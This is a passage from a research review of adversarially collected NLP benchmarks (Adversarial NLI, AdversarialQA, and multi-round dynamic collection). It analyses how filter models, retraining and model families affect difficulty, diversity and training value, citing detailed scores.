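These comparisons are also less informative because much of the trained models' scores on the later rounds may come from patterns in how the writers phrased hypotheses for each label. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the passages, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Including the passages added 24 points on round 1 but only 2.6 on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3. All three models also scored three to five points lower on questions by writers who were not in the training data, a difference that Nie and colleagues called negligible. XLNet's lead may partly be because it was better at picking up writing habits.

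### Did BERT and XLNet outperform the filter models?

Nie and colleagues state that BERT and XLNet outperformed the RoBERTa filter models of rounds 2 and 3. The numbers are correct, but the comparison isn't fair. On round 3, BERT scored 43.5% and XLNet scored 48.3% after training on 100,000 of that round's examples, while the round 3 filter model scored 20.4% without having trained on any of them.

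With the same training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by 0.6 points on round 2 and 0.9 on round 3. But a BERT trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and all three rounds, without FEVER, scored slightly higher than the best RoBERTa on both rounds, with 49.0% on round 2 and 46.1% on round 3. XLNet, unlike BERT, beat the fully trained RoBERTa with the same data.

RoBERTa beat BERT by five points on MultiNLI after the same training, so their near-tie is still some evidence of a same-family penalty, though weaker than originally claimed.

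A fairer test of that claim would use models that had seen rounds 1 and 2 but not round 3. Under those conditions, BERT scored 33.4%, about chance, and the RoBERTa filter model scored 20.4%. The 13-point gap includes the effect of testing the same model that was used as the filter, as well as any effect of model family.

Nie and colleagues also wrote that RoBERTa's weaknesses "cannot be mitigated by more examples alone", but its score on round 3 rose from 20.4% to 44.4% after it trained on that round's examples. More examples clearly helped, whether RoBERTa learned the intended inferences from them or only the writers' habits.

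### Five models with the same training

In the published 2022 version of their study, Williams and colleagues compared five large models, all trained on all of the training data. BART, ELECTRA and ALBERT are transformers from 2019 and 2020, each with its own pretraining. They report the average probability that a model gave to the correct label, rather than its accuracy, for each of five types of inference. The table shows the mean across the five types on the development sets.

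| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BART | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| XLNet | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ELECTRA | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ALBERT | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

RoBERTa tied for first on round 1, where BERT was the filter, but came last on rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the filter. On round 3 it was last for all five types. ELECTRA was well behind RoBERTa on round 1 but clearly ahead on round 3, so a difference in general strength can't explain both results.

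This is better evidence of a same-family penalty than the original table, because it covers more models and none has a training advantage. The penalty also seems to depend on the pretrained model rather than its developer. Facebook built both RoBERTa and BART, but BART did about as well as XLNet on round 3.

Williams and colleagues also found that RoBERTa's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with those of a round 3 filter model, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the other four models. RoBERTa therefore still resembled the filter after much more training. However, some of the link between resembling the filter and scoring low is automatic, because a model that agrees with the filter on a round 3 question is usually wrong.

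### What kinds of questions fooled the models

Retraining should also change the mix of questions people write from round to round. Williams and colleagues describe writers as trying different tricks and then settling on those that fool the current filter model.

Nie and colleagues looked for such changes by classifying 500 development examples from each round. They found that numerical reasoning became much rarer, but their paper reports its share in round 3 as 10% in a table and 17% in the text. Only the 10% figure is consistent with the table's average over the three rounds.

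In the later, more thorough study, a linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development examples, marking a type of inference only if a person would need it to reach the right answer. The linguist marked numerical reasoning in 20.3% of the round 3 examples, which is closer to the figure in the original text.

The five types overlap, because one question can require several:

- Numerical questions involve dates, ages or counting.
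- Basic ones rely on synonyms, negation, comparison or simple logic.
- Reference questions require working out who or what a name or pronoun refers to.
- Tricky ones use wordplay, rearranged sentences or implied meanings.
- Reasoning questions need outside knowledge or a judgement about what is plausible.

| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
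| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 40% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 42% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 33% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 26% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 73% |

The fall in numerical questions may not be due to retraining, because round 3 also introduced the new text sources and writers had fewer numbers to work with. About 73% of the passages in round 2 contained a number, compared with 42% in round 3.

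The last column separates the effect of the new sources from that of retraining. Williams and colleagues report figures for all Wikipedia passages across the three rounds. Subtracting the 2,000 examples from rounds 1 and 2 leaves about 200 from round 3, and around 40% of those involved numbers, the same share as in round 1. The drop therefore comes mostly or entirely from the new sources rather than from retraining.

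RoBERTa had nevertheless improved on numerical questions. On those from round 2, a round 2 filter model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.19, while a round 3 filter model gave it 0.50. But a type of inference covers many different questions, and writers working from Wikipedia evidently found new numerical ones that the retrained model still got wrong.

The other rows give modest evidence that questions became more complex. On Wikipedia passages, the average question involved about 1.8 of the five types in round 1, 2.0 in round 2 and 2.1 in round 3. But the last figure is based on only about 200 examples, and the labels are partly subjective. A second expert relabelled 300 examples and agreed with the first on the broad types 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The first increase also coincides with the switch from BERT to RoBERTa, so we can't attribute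 it to retraining alone.

### Why retraining might increase the family penalty

Some of a model's mistakes come from gaps in its fine-tuning data and disappear after it is trained on similar examples. Others may come from its pretraining, and a little fine-tuning does not remove them. Retraining would then eliminate mostly the first kind, so the next round would contain a larger share of the second. A family with different pretraining would not make all the same mistakes, so the later rounds would be relatively easier for it. The results suggest this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because Nie and colleagues never collected a comparison round without retraining.

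The hypothesis predicts that the same-family penalty grows from round 2 to round 3, and several comparisons fit. BERT's lead over RoBERTa after ordinary training grew from 3.5 to 6.7 points. XLNet's lead over RoBERTa after full training grew from 1.8 to 3.9 points, and the other models in the five-way comparison also increased their lead or roughly kept it. But the penalty for being the exact filter model, compared with a RoBERTa that had only ordinary training, shrank from 6.1 to 1.7 points.

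Nie and colleagues ran their models on NLI stress tests that other researchers had built for specific skills, and the results also suggest that training corrects some mistakes more easily than others. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its negation score stayed at about 62%, although they list negation among the skills that ANLI training helped. Questions that depend on negation also became much more common in ANLI between the first and third rounds.

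However, negation is a poor example of a family weakness, because BERT and XLNet scored 65% and 60% on the same stress test after full training. A mistake that persists after retraining may be hard for every model of that generation. It may also still be correctable with more training, even after persisting through two rounds, given how much RoBERTa gained from training on round 3. ANLI can support at most a version of the hypothesis in which later rounds collect what the family did not learn from the earlier ones.

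The new text sources could also explain the growing gaps, since model families with different pretraining may handle news or fiction differently. Separating the two causes requires collecting questions from the same sources with and without retraining, which later researchers did over many more rounds. Phang and colleagues also re-analysed ANLI in their wider study of filtering.

### GPT-3 and later models

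GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, came from a different family than any of the filter models, but it still scored "not much above chance", according to the 2020 draft by Williams and colleagues. As of their 2022 version, the best models still had not reached 70%. The later rounds were therefore hard, at least at first, for more than just models related to RoBERTa.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer models and reran the fully trained RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues had released. The newer models received a plain instruction with no examples, and all except Grok 4.7 had to answer without reasoning first.

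| Model | Average over the three rounds |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (with reasoning, on a smaller sample) | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa (2019, trained on ANLI) | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

The top scores are not far below human agreement. When Nie and colleagues collected the data, individual checkers chose the writer's label about 84% to 86% of the time. The table omits the strongest models of late 2026, and reasoning might have raised several of the scores, so it doesn't show how close current AI is to human agreement.

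Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also report two of the models' scores separately for each round. They correct these scores for any constant preference for one label, which adds about two points to the OLMo averages.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI | 73.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 74.0% | 61.1% | 56.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.0% | 50.1% | 47.5% |

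Both OLMo models lost 12.9 points between rounds 1 and 2, although neither round used an OLMo model as its filter. RoBERTa lost 24.2 points. If the OLMo drop reflects how much harder round 2 is for an unrelated model family, about half of RoBERTa's drop comes from general difficulty and the other half, around 11 points, comes from being in the same family as the filter.

Model strength probably doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller OLMo was ten points behind RoBERTa on round 1 but slightly ahead on round 2. Familiarity with the passages doesn't explain it either, because OLMo's pretraining data contained text from similar shares of the passages checked in each round (72% in round 1 and 71% in round 2). However, the estimate assumes that the gap between two models would otherwise stay the same from round to round, which may not be true.

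RoBERTa's extra loss barely changed in round 3. The larger OLMo model led RoBERTa by 11.8 points on round 2 and 11.3 on round 3, while the smaller one's lead rose from 0.8 to 2.0. These results support a family penalty but give little evidence that another cycle of retraining increased it.

The new scores also show that adversarial collection made answer-revealing patterns weaker in ANLI than in MultiNLI, but didn't eliminate them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A simple word-based classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 54% on MultiNLI and 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds.

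ANLI has been public for years, so newer models might have memorised it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training data of an earlier OLMo version and found text from only 1% to 4% of the longer ANLI hypotheses, so memorisation probably doesn't explain OLMo's scores. The training data of Qwen, GPT-4o and Grok are not public.

Some of ANLI's answers have also gone out of date. In one round 2 question, the passage describes a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The official answer is that this is definitely correct, which was true in 2019, but a model that uses today's date would be marked wrong.

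## AdversarialQA: one task collected against three models

Nie and colleagues changed the filter model, its training data and the text sources from round to round, which makes the effects hard to separate. Bartolo and colleagues changed only the filter model. To build AdversarialQA, they had crowd workers write questions against three different models, using the same reading task and the same source of passages each time. They did not retrain a model on the new questions between collections, so the three sets are not successive rounds.

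The task comes from SQuAD, a 2016 dataset in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by marking a stretch of the text. The filter models were BiDAF (an older recurrent network), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, all trained on SQuAD alone. Each model has its own set of 12,000 questions, with 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

### What counted as beating the model

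The writer typed a question, highlighted the answer in the passage and then saw the model's answer. To decide who had won, the system compared the two answers using F1, a measure of word overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the person's answer, with recall $R$, the share of the person's words that are in the model's answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model won if its F1 was above 40%. If the person highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", precision was two thirds, recall was 100% and F1 was 80%, so the model won. A model that gave only one word of a five-word answer scored 33% and lost. On the questions that made it into the dataset, the filter models' F1 averaged only 5–6%, so few of their answers can have come close to the 40% threshold.

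Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. These rates are far higher than the 8–18% in Adversarial NLI, but the two sets measure different things. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) classes the AdversarialQA rates as "claimed" because they include questions that no second person had checked. If the same share of questions had failed checking as later did in the validation and test sets, the rates would fall to roughly 52%, 40% and 36%.

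How often writers fool a model also depends on the collection rules and on who the writers are. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to AdversarialQA, workers fooled a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa only 20.7% of the time. They could submit questions that the model got right, whereas the original writers had to beat the model a certain number of times before submitting. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) reports that a team of linguists, in a contest on the same kind of task, fooled the model 62% of the time before expert validation.

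Of the 1,386 people who completed the training task, 752 qualified to write questions. Bartolo and colleagues then reviewed samples of each worker's questions and removed 99 workers and all their work. For the validation and test sets, at least three other people answered each question, and a question stayed only if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. The pass rate was 88.0% for questions written against BiDAF, 85.4% for BERT and 82.6% for RoBERTa.

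These checks are especially important in adversarial collection, because a writer who highlights the wrong answer also "beats" a model that finds the right one. Requiring only one match out of three is lenient, so some wrong answers probably remain.

### The same model with a different random seed

By construction, the filter models score zero on exact match, the share of answers identical to the writer's. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. They wanted to find out how much of the difficulty was specific to one set of weights. The table shows the results on the validation questions written against each model.

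| Filter model | Exact match, original | Exact match, retrained | F1, original | F1, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 19.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 15.7% | 6.1% | 25.8% |

Test-set results were similar, with exact-match scores of 11.6%, 18.9% and 16.1%. The standard deviation across the ten copies was only about one point, so the recovery does not depend on a few lucky runs.

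BiDAF is a weaker model in general, so its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that its mistakes were more stable than BERT's. On the test sets, the retrained copies of all three models had exact-match scores that were 20% to 25% of their scores on ordinary SQuAD questions.

Comparisons between model families have to use the retrained scores. On the test questions written against RoBERTa, the original RoBERTa scored 5.9% F1, retrained copies averaged 26.7%, and a SQuAD-trained BERT scored 28.9%. Changing RoBERTa's seed therefore removes all but about two points of its 23-point gap with BERT, so most of that gap is not a family effect. Bartolo and colleagues suggested making the questions depend less on one copy by using ensembles, as Nie and colleagues did in their later rounds.

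### BERT against RoBERTa

The seed test can't show whether the remaining difficulty affects one model family or every model, but a comparison between families can. The table gives F1 scores on the test sets, averaged over ten runs with new seeds, so no score comes from an original filter model. "Everything" means SQuAD plus the training questions from all three collections.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
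|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 70.1% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| BERT | SQuAD | 86.9% | 60.5% | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 86.3% | 64.3% | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| BiDAF | Everything | 70.4% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 27.4% |
| BERT | Everything | 87.2% | 71.0% | 62.2% | 54.2% |
| RoBERTa | Everything | 86.9% | 74.1% | 65.1% | 52.7% |
| People | – | – | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

Much of the difficulty affects all models. When trained only on SQuAD, every model, including BiDAF, scores lower as the filter model gets stronger. Phang and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they tested many SQuAD-trained transformers on the three sets. They also saw signs that the sets hurt the filter models more than other models, but they tested only two filter models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and considered that too few for firm conclusions.

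After training on all the data, BERT and RoBERTa each do worse than the other on the questions written against them. RoBERTa leads by 2.9 points on the questions written against BERT, and BERT leads by 1.5 points on those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues took this as a sign that each "model class" may have its own weaknesses.

BERT's 1.5-point lead is small. Both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, so a single run of each would put RoBERTa ahead about one time in seven. But the scores are averages of ten runs, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the lead. BERT also led on these questions with all nine combinations of training data that Bartolo and colleagues tried, by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

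But all nine comparisons use the same 1,000 test questions. A score on a test that size has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, though some of that error cancels out when two models answer the same questions. BERT's lead could plausibly disappear on a new set of questions.

Neither BERT nor RoBERTa filtered the questions written against BiDAF, so those questions provide a baseline for comparing the two. After full training, RoBERTa leads BERT by 3.1 points on them, almost the same as its 2.9-point lead on the questions written against BERT. By this measure, the 2.9-point lead reflects RoBERTa's general strength and is not evidence of a weakness specific to BERT. The result on the questions written against RoBERTa is more informative, because RoBERTa trails BERT by 1.5 points there, a swing of 4.6 points from its lead on the BiDAF questions.

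Before training on the new questions, both BERT and RoBERTa seem to have been at a disadvantage on questions collected against their own family. RoBERTa led BERT by 3.8 points on questions collected against BiDAF and by 7.6 on those collected against BERT, but trailed by 2.2 on those collected against RoBERTa. With the BiDAF gap as the baseline, this implies a same-family penalty of about four points for BERT and six for RoBERTa. If so, training on all the data removed BERT's penalty but left most of RoBERTa's.

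These estimates depend on which questions serve as the neutral set. BERT is slightly ahead of RoBERTa on ordinary SQuAD, which was collected without a filter model. With SQuAD as the baseline, the penalties after full training are 3.2 points for BERT and 1.2 for RoBERTa. Neither baseline is ideal, because both sets are easier than the questions collected against BERT and RoBERTa, and the gap between two models can change with difficulty. The total swing between BERT's and RoBERTa's questions is 4.4 points with either baseline, and it is the firmest evidence here of a family effect.

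BERT's SQuAD-only score on its own test questions is 35.9% in this comparison but 29.4% in the seed test. Both are averages of ten runs, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Using the lower figure would raise BERT's initial penalty from about four points to ten.

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, a single ELECTRA run trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA beat the average of six RoBERTa runs by 2.6 points on the questions collected against BiDAF, 3.3 on those collected against BERT and 4.9 on those collected against RoBERTa. The larger lead on the RoBERTa set is consistent with filtering having made those questions especially hard for RoBERTa models. But ELECTRA's lead also grew between the BiDAF and BERT sets, and RoBERTa filtered neither, so a stronger model may simply gain more on harder questions.

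Two very different systems may share fewer mistakes. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions against either a text-search system or a recurrent network. The questions aimed at the search system also fooled neural networks. The accuracy of one network that no writer had targeted dropped from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on the first batch. But the questions aimed at the recurrent network had little effect on the search system. Whether a question fools other systems can therefore depend on which system was the filter.

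Transfer also depends on the strength of the target model. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) reports that machine-written questions aimed at strong language models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally transferred to weaker ones. The exception was a forecasting test in which questions aimed at OpenAI's o1-mini were unusually easy for other models, possibly because o1-mini forecast poorly despite its strong benchmark results.

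### How the questions changed

| Average per question | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of words shared with the passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Words in the answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A question that repeats the passage's wording is easy to answer by matching words, and all three models did worse when the question and passage shared fewer words. Most of the drop in overlap is between SQuAD and the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest filter. Some of that drop may be due to the instructions, which told people to avoid words from the paragraph. The smaller changes between the three adversarial sets are better evidence of what a stronger filter does.

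Writers also moved away from questions with easily recognised answers. The adversarial sets have fewer "when" and "how" questions than SQuAD, and more "which", "where" and "why" questions. Fewer answers are dates, names or numbers, which a model can often find by looking for the right type of word.

Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 validation questions from each set by the kind of comprehension they required. The passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of the SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the filter model got stronger. For example, one question asks which musician appeared in the film *Stormy Monday*, and answering it takes outside knowledge because the passage lists Sting among the cast without mentioning his profession.

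Comparison questions, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?", were instead most common against BiDAF. They made up 11% of the sample written against it, but just 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably much worse at them. In DROP, another reading test, 60% of the sampled questions involved comparisons. After the same SQuAD training, BiDAF scored 8.6% F1 on DROP, BERT 28.9% and RoBERTa 39.4%.

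The counts are small (eleven questions against one and three), but they illustrate Bowman and Dahl's objection that a filtered test can lose its questions on skills the filter model already has. Retraining could cause the same kind of loss if the filter model learned a skill in one round and writers then stopped testing it.

Human F1 also fell, from 78.5% on BiDAF's questions to 73.7% on RoBERTa's. Exact match rose slightly before falling, at 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% on the three sets. The lower scores could mean that the questions were more demanding, that more of them were ambiguous or that more of the official answers were wrong. These explanations can account for only part of the models' difficulty, because the fully trained RoBERTa lost 21 points between the same two sets while people lost five.

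A model in the loop doesn't always make questions harder for people. In a trial by Wallace and colleagues, experienced quiz players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed in earlier on the adversarial questions.

### The BiDAF questions aged fastest

A test collected against a weak model can become outdated quickly. Bartolo and colleagues illustrate this with the questions collected against BiDAF, on which BiDAF's F1 score was 5.5% and RoBERTa's was 73.2%, close to the human score of 78.5%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since retrained copies of BiDAF scored 21.3%, or 27.0% after training on all the data. Even so, a fully trained RoBERTa scored 47 points higher than a fully trained BiDAF.

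RoBERTa made most of this progress without adversarial training, scoring 64.3% on the questions collected against BiDAF after training on SQuAD alone. When trained on all the data, the better of BERT and RoBERTa was 4.4 points below people on the BiDAF questions, 11.8 below on the BERT questions and 19.5 below on the RoBERTa questions. A year later, an ELECTRA model trained partly on machine-written questions had reduced these gaps to 1.6, 6.6 and 12.7 points. The gap was still larger for questions collected against stronger models.

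The questions written against BiDAF remained useful for training. After training on 10,000 of them, RoBERTa scored 39.9% on the questions written against RoBERTa, almost as high as the 41.0% it scored after training on 10,000 questions from that same set. Training on 10,000 SQuAD questions gave 22.1%. Because the two models are very different, this transfer is further evidence that much of the difficulty is general. BiDAF learned little from any of the adversarial sets, so the benefit depends on the model being trained.

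Training only on adversarial questions lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD. It scored 82.8% after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 80.0%, 75.1% and 72.1% after training on the sets written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this loss. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) later examined the value of such training data in a large randomized study.

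The 2021 follow-up also tested whether a retrained model was harder for people to fool, as a second round would have required. Training RoBERTa on all three adversarial sets as well as SQuAD lowered the average fooling rate from 20.7% to 17.6%. Adding about 315,000 machine-written questions lowered it to 8.8%. The human-written questions from one collection made RoBERTa only slightly harder to fool, even though they doubled its F1 score on the existing questions written against it.

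Other adversarial question sets have become easier for models at different speeds. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) calculated a score that is positive when skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly. They scored four sets, not including AdversarialQA. The quiz questions from Wallace and colleagues had the highest score in 2020, and although it fell sharply as newer models entered the comparison, it was still positive in 2024. The score for FM2, a fact-checking set, had been negative since 2022, so FM2 was no longer harder for models than for people.

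Some of the difficulty remained for models that came after the early transformers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models scored substantially lower on adversarial reading questions than on ordinary SQuAD. The adversarial questions included a set from Dynabench, a platform for collecting examples against newer models.

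## Twenty rounds with and without retraining

Neither Adversarial NLI nor AdversarialQA isolates the effect of retraining. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran an experiment that does. They collected NLI examples for 20 rounds in three parallel arms. Writers in one arm faced a filter model that the researchers retrained after every round. In another arm the model never changed, and in the third there was no model to fool. (Eric Wallace had also led the 2018 study of quiz questions.)

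The aim was to find out whether adversarial examples make good training data. *Dynabench* (2021) notes that having a model in the loop is obviously useful for evaluation but less clearly useful for training. Much of the doubt about training came from a randomized experiment published the same year.

### One round with randomly assigned writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues describe that experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 people to three groups and had them write questions about passages taken from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. One group tried to fool BERT-Large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-Large, and the third wrote without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and writers facing a model earned another $0.15 each time they fooled it. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

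Bartolo and colleagues compared their adversarial questions with SQuAD, which had different writers and instructions. Random assignment and a shared pool of passages remove most such differences.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,300 questions each from the BERT group's passages. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the same group's questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT, with the same number per passage as the first. The third contained questions from the writers who worked without a model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores on some of the tests.

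| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same group | Trained on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
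| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first four tests and hurt on the other four. The first four are all adversarial, including DROP, whose writers also had to fool a model. BERT showed a similar pattern, doing significantly better with ordinary training questions on nine of 12 outside datasets. ELECTRA gained nothing from questions written to fool it, even on AdversarialQA. Adding the 23,100 original training questions to each set narrowed some of the differences, but adversarial data still did not clearly help outside adversarial tests.

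The random questions were usually better training data than the ones that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong answer keys could also explain this result, because people checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong official answer is likely to count as fooling the model. Nie and colleagues found that model errors confirmed by people made better training data than unchecked examples.

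The writers' questions also became less varied in how they began. When writers worked without a model, 37% of the questions in the development set began with "what". The share was 44% among questions written to fool BERT and 52% among those that succeeded. The share beginning with "when" fell from 13% to 9% and then to 4%. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had a financial reason to stop asking for them. Kaushik and colleagues proposed giving writers existing questions to edit, which would limit how far they drifted towards one kind of question.

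Retraining might also keep the questions varied, but a single round can't test that.

### How other models did on questions that fooled ELECTRA

Unlike Adversarial NLI, the experiment also produced an unfiltered set of questions about the same passages, which can serve as a baseline for the three explanations of a low score. The table shows exact-match scores for models fine-tuned on the same number of original questions, before any training on the new ones. The ELECTRA model in the table is a retrained copy of the filter model. The filter model itself scored zero on the questions that had fooled it.

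| Model | Questions written without a model | Questions that fooled ELECTRA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, retrained | 53.6% | 25.9% | 27.7 points |
| BERT | 55.7% | 36.7% | 19.0 points |
| RoBERTa | 62.7% | 48.3% | 14.4 points |

All three explanations seem to apply. Every model lost at least 14 points, which suggests general difficulty. The retrained ELECTRA lost nine points more than BERT and 13 more than RoBERTa, as expected from a family effect. The remaining gap, between 25.9% and zero, was specific to the copy that did the filtering, although that copy had also trained on more data.

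The evidence for the family effect is tentative. When trained on all 23,100 original questions, BERT scored only 23.3% on the questions that fooled ELECTRA, 13 points lower than when trained on fewer questions, and the paper does not explain why. The equivalent comparison for questions that fooled BERT is unusable because the paper prints identical scores and standard deviations for BERT and ELECTRA, which looks like a copying error.

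### Three arms and ten passages

Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages because running 20 rounds on a large set would have been very expensive. In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022), Kiela, a co-author of both experiments, adds that the researchers also wanted some hope of reaching saturation, a broad range of language phenomena, and a test set that could cover that range.

The experiment started from a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. Each arm collected 550 statements per round, or 11,000 over the twenty rounds, an average of 1,100 per passage. That is far more per passage than in the work of Kaushik and colleagues, whose writers produced five questions at a time about each of thousands of passages.

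Comparing the frozen-model arm with the no-model arm shows the effect of giving writers a model to fool. The retrained and frozen arms use the same passages and underlying model, so any difference between them comes from retraining.

The researchers judged the three datasets by training models on them and scoring the models on a separate test. Experts wrote 1,000 test examples designed to cover a wide range of inferences, and the researchers removed 21 after checking. A model could not score well just by learning one group of crowd workers' habits, because the test did not come from any of the three arms.

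The ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. RoBERTa scored 84.4% with the retrained arm's examples, making 26% fewer errors than with the ordinary ones. That implies a score of about 79% with the ordinary examples, or roughly 205 mistakes on the test, compared with 153 with the retrained arm's.

The results of the early rounds may explain why shorter studies found so little benefit. Kaushik and colleagues collected one round, and Nie and colleagues collected three. In this experiment, anyone who stopped that early would have concluded that ordinary collection was better. Wallace and colleagues argue that a single round covers only some of the phenomena in a task, while many rounds can cover most of them.

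The crossover came after four rounds here, but its timing probably depends on the size of a round and the number of passages. With 55 statements per passage in each round, ordinary writers could still find plenty of new things to say at first. By the end they had written over a thousand statements about each passage and were more likely to repeat themselves, while a model steered the other writers away from obvious statements.

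### What retraining did to variety

Wallace and colleagues measured each dataset's variety by counting its distinct pairs of adjacent words and by calculating how similar its examples were to one another.

| Measure | No model | Frozen RoBERTa | Retrained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity between examples (lower means more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

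Repeated phrases such as "the man was born in" add few new word pairs to a dataset, so a higher count of distinct pairs suggests more varied wording. The retrained arm had about 10% more pairs than the no-model arm, but the frozen model accounted for about two thirds of that increase, and retraining added only a further 3%. The count can also rise because the statements are longer, even if they make the same kinds of point.

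The effect of retraining is clearer in the similarity score. Examples written with a frozen model were slightly more alike than those written with no model, while examples written with a retrained model were the least alike of the three arms. A likely reason is that a trick that fools a frozen model keeps working for all 20 rounds, so writers can reuse it with small changes. These changes are enough to add new pairs, but the sentences still resemble each other. Retraining makes an old trick less likely to work.

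These differences are small. The similarity score was 1.7 points, or about 4%, lower in the retrained arm than in the no-model arm. Both measures describe wording rather than reasoning, and two statements can share no words but still require the same subtraction of dates. The hand-labelled shift in types of inference over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI is closer to a measure of reasoning, but new text sources were also introduced between rounds, which confounds the comparison.

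The adversarial examples also had more complex syntax than ordinary ones. They contained fewer annotation artifacts, probably because the filter model had already learned many of those clues.

The retrained arm's examples were more diverse and more difficult, and they had fewer give-away patterns. Any of these differences could have produced the better scores. Kiela summarises the findings as "Diversity is key", which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary diversity by itself. To separate the effects, researchers would have to train on subsets that are equally difficult but differ in diversity.

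An earlier experiment found that a model in the loop changes people's language even before any retraining. In three rounds, with retraining in between, crowd workers for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) wrote offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. A comparison group wrote offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. In round 1, the adversarial messages already contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms and required a more sophisticated understanding of language. A classifier can easily learn a list of swear words, so writers had to be offensive in other ways.

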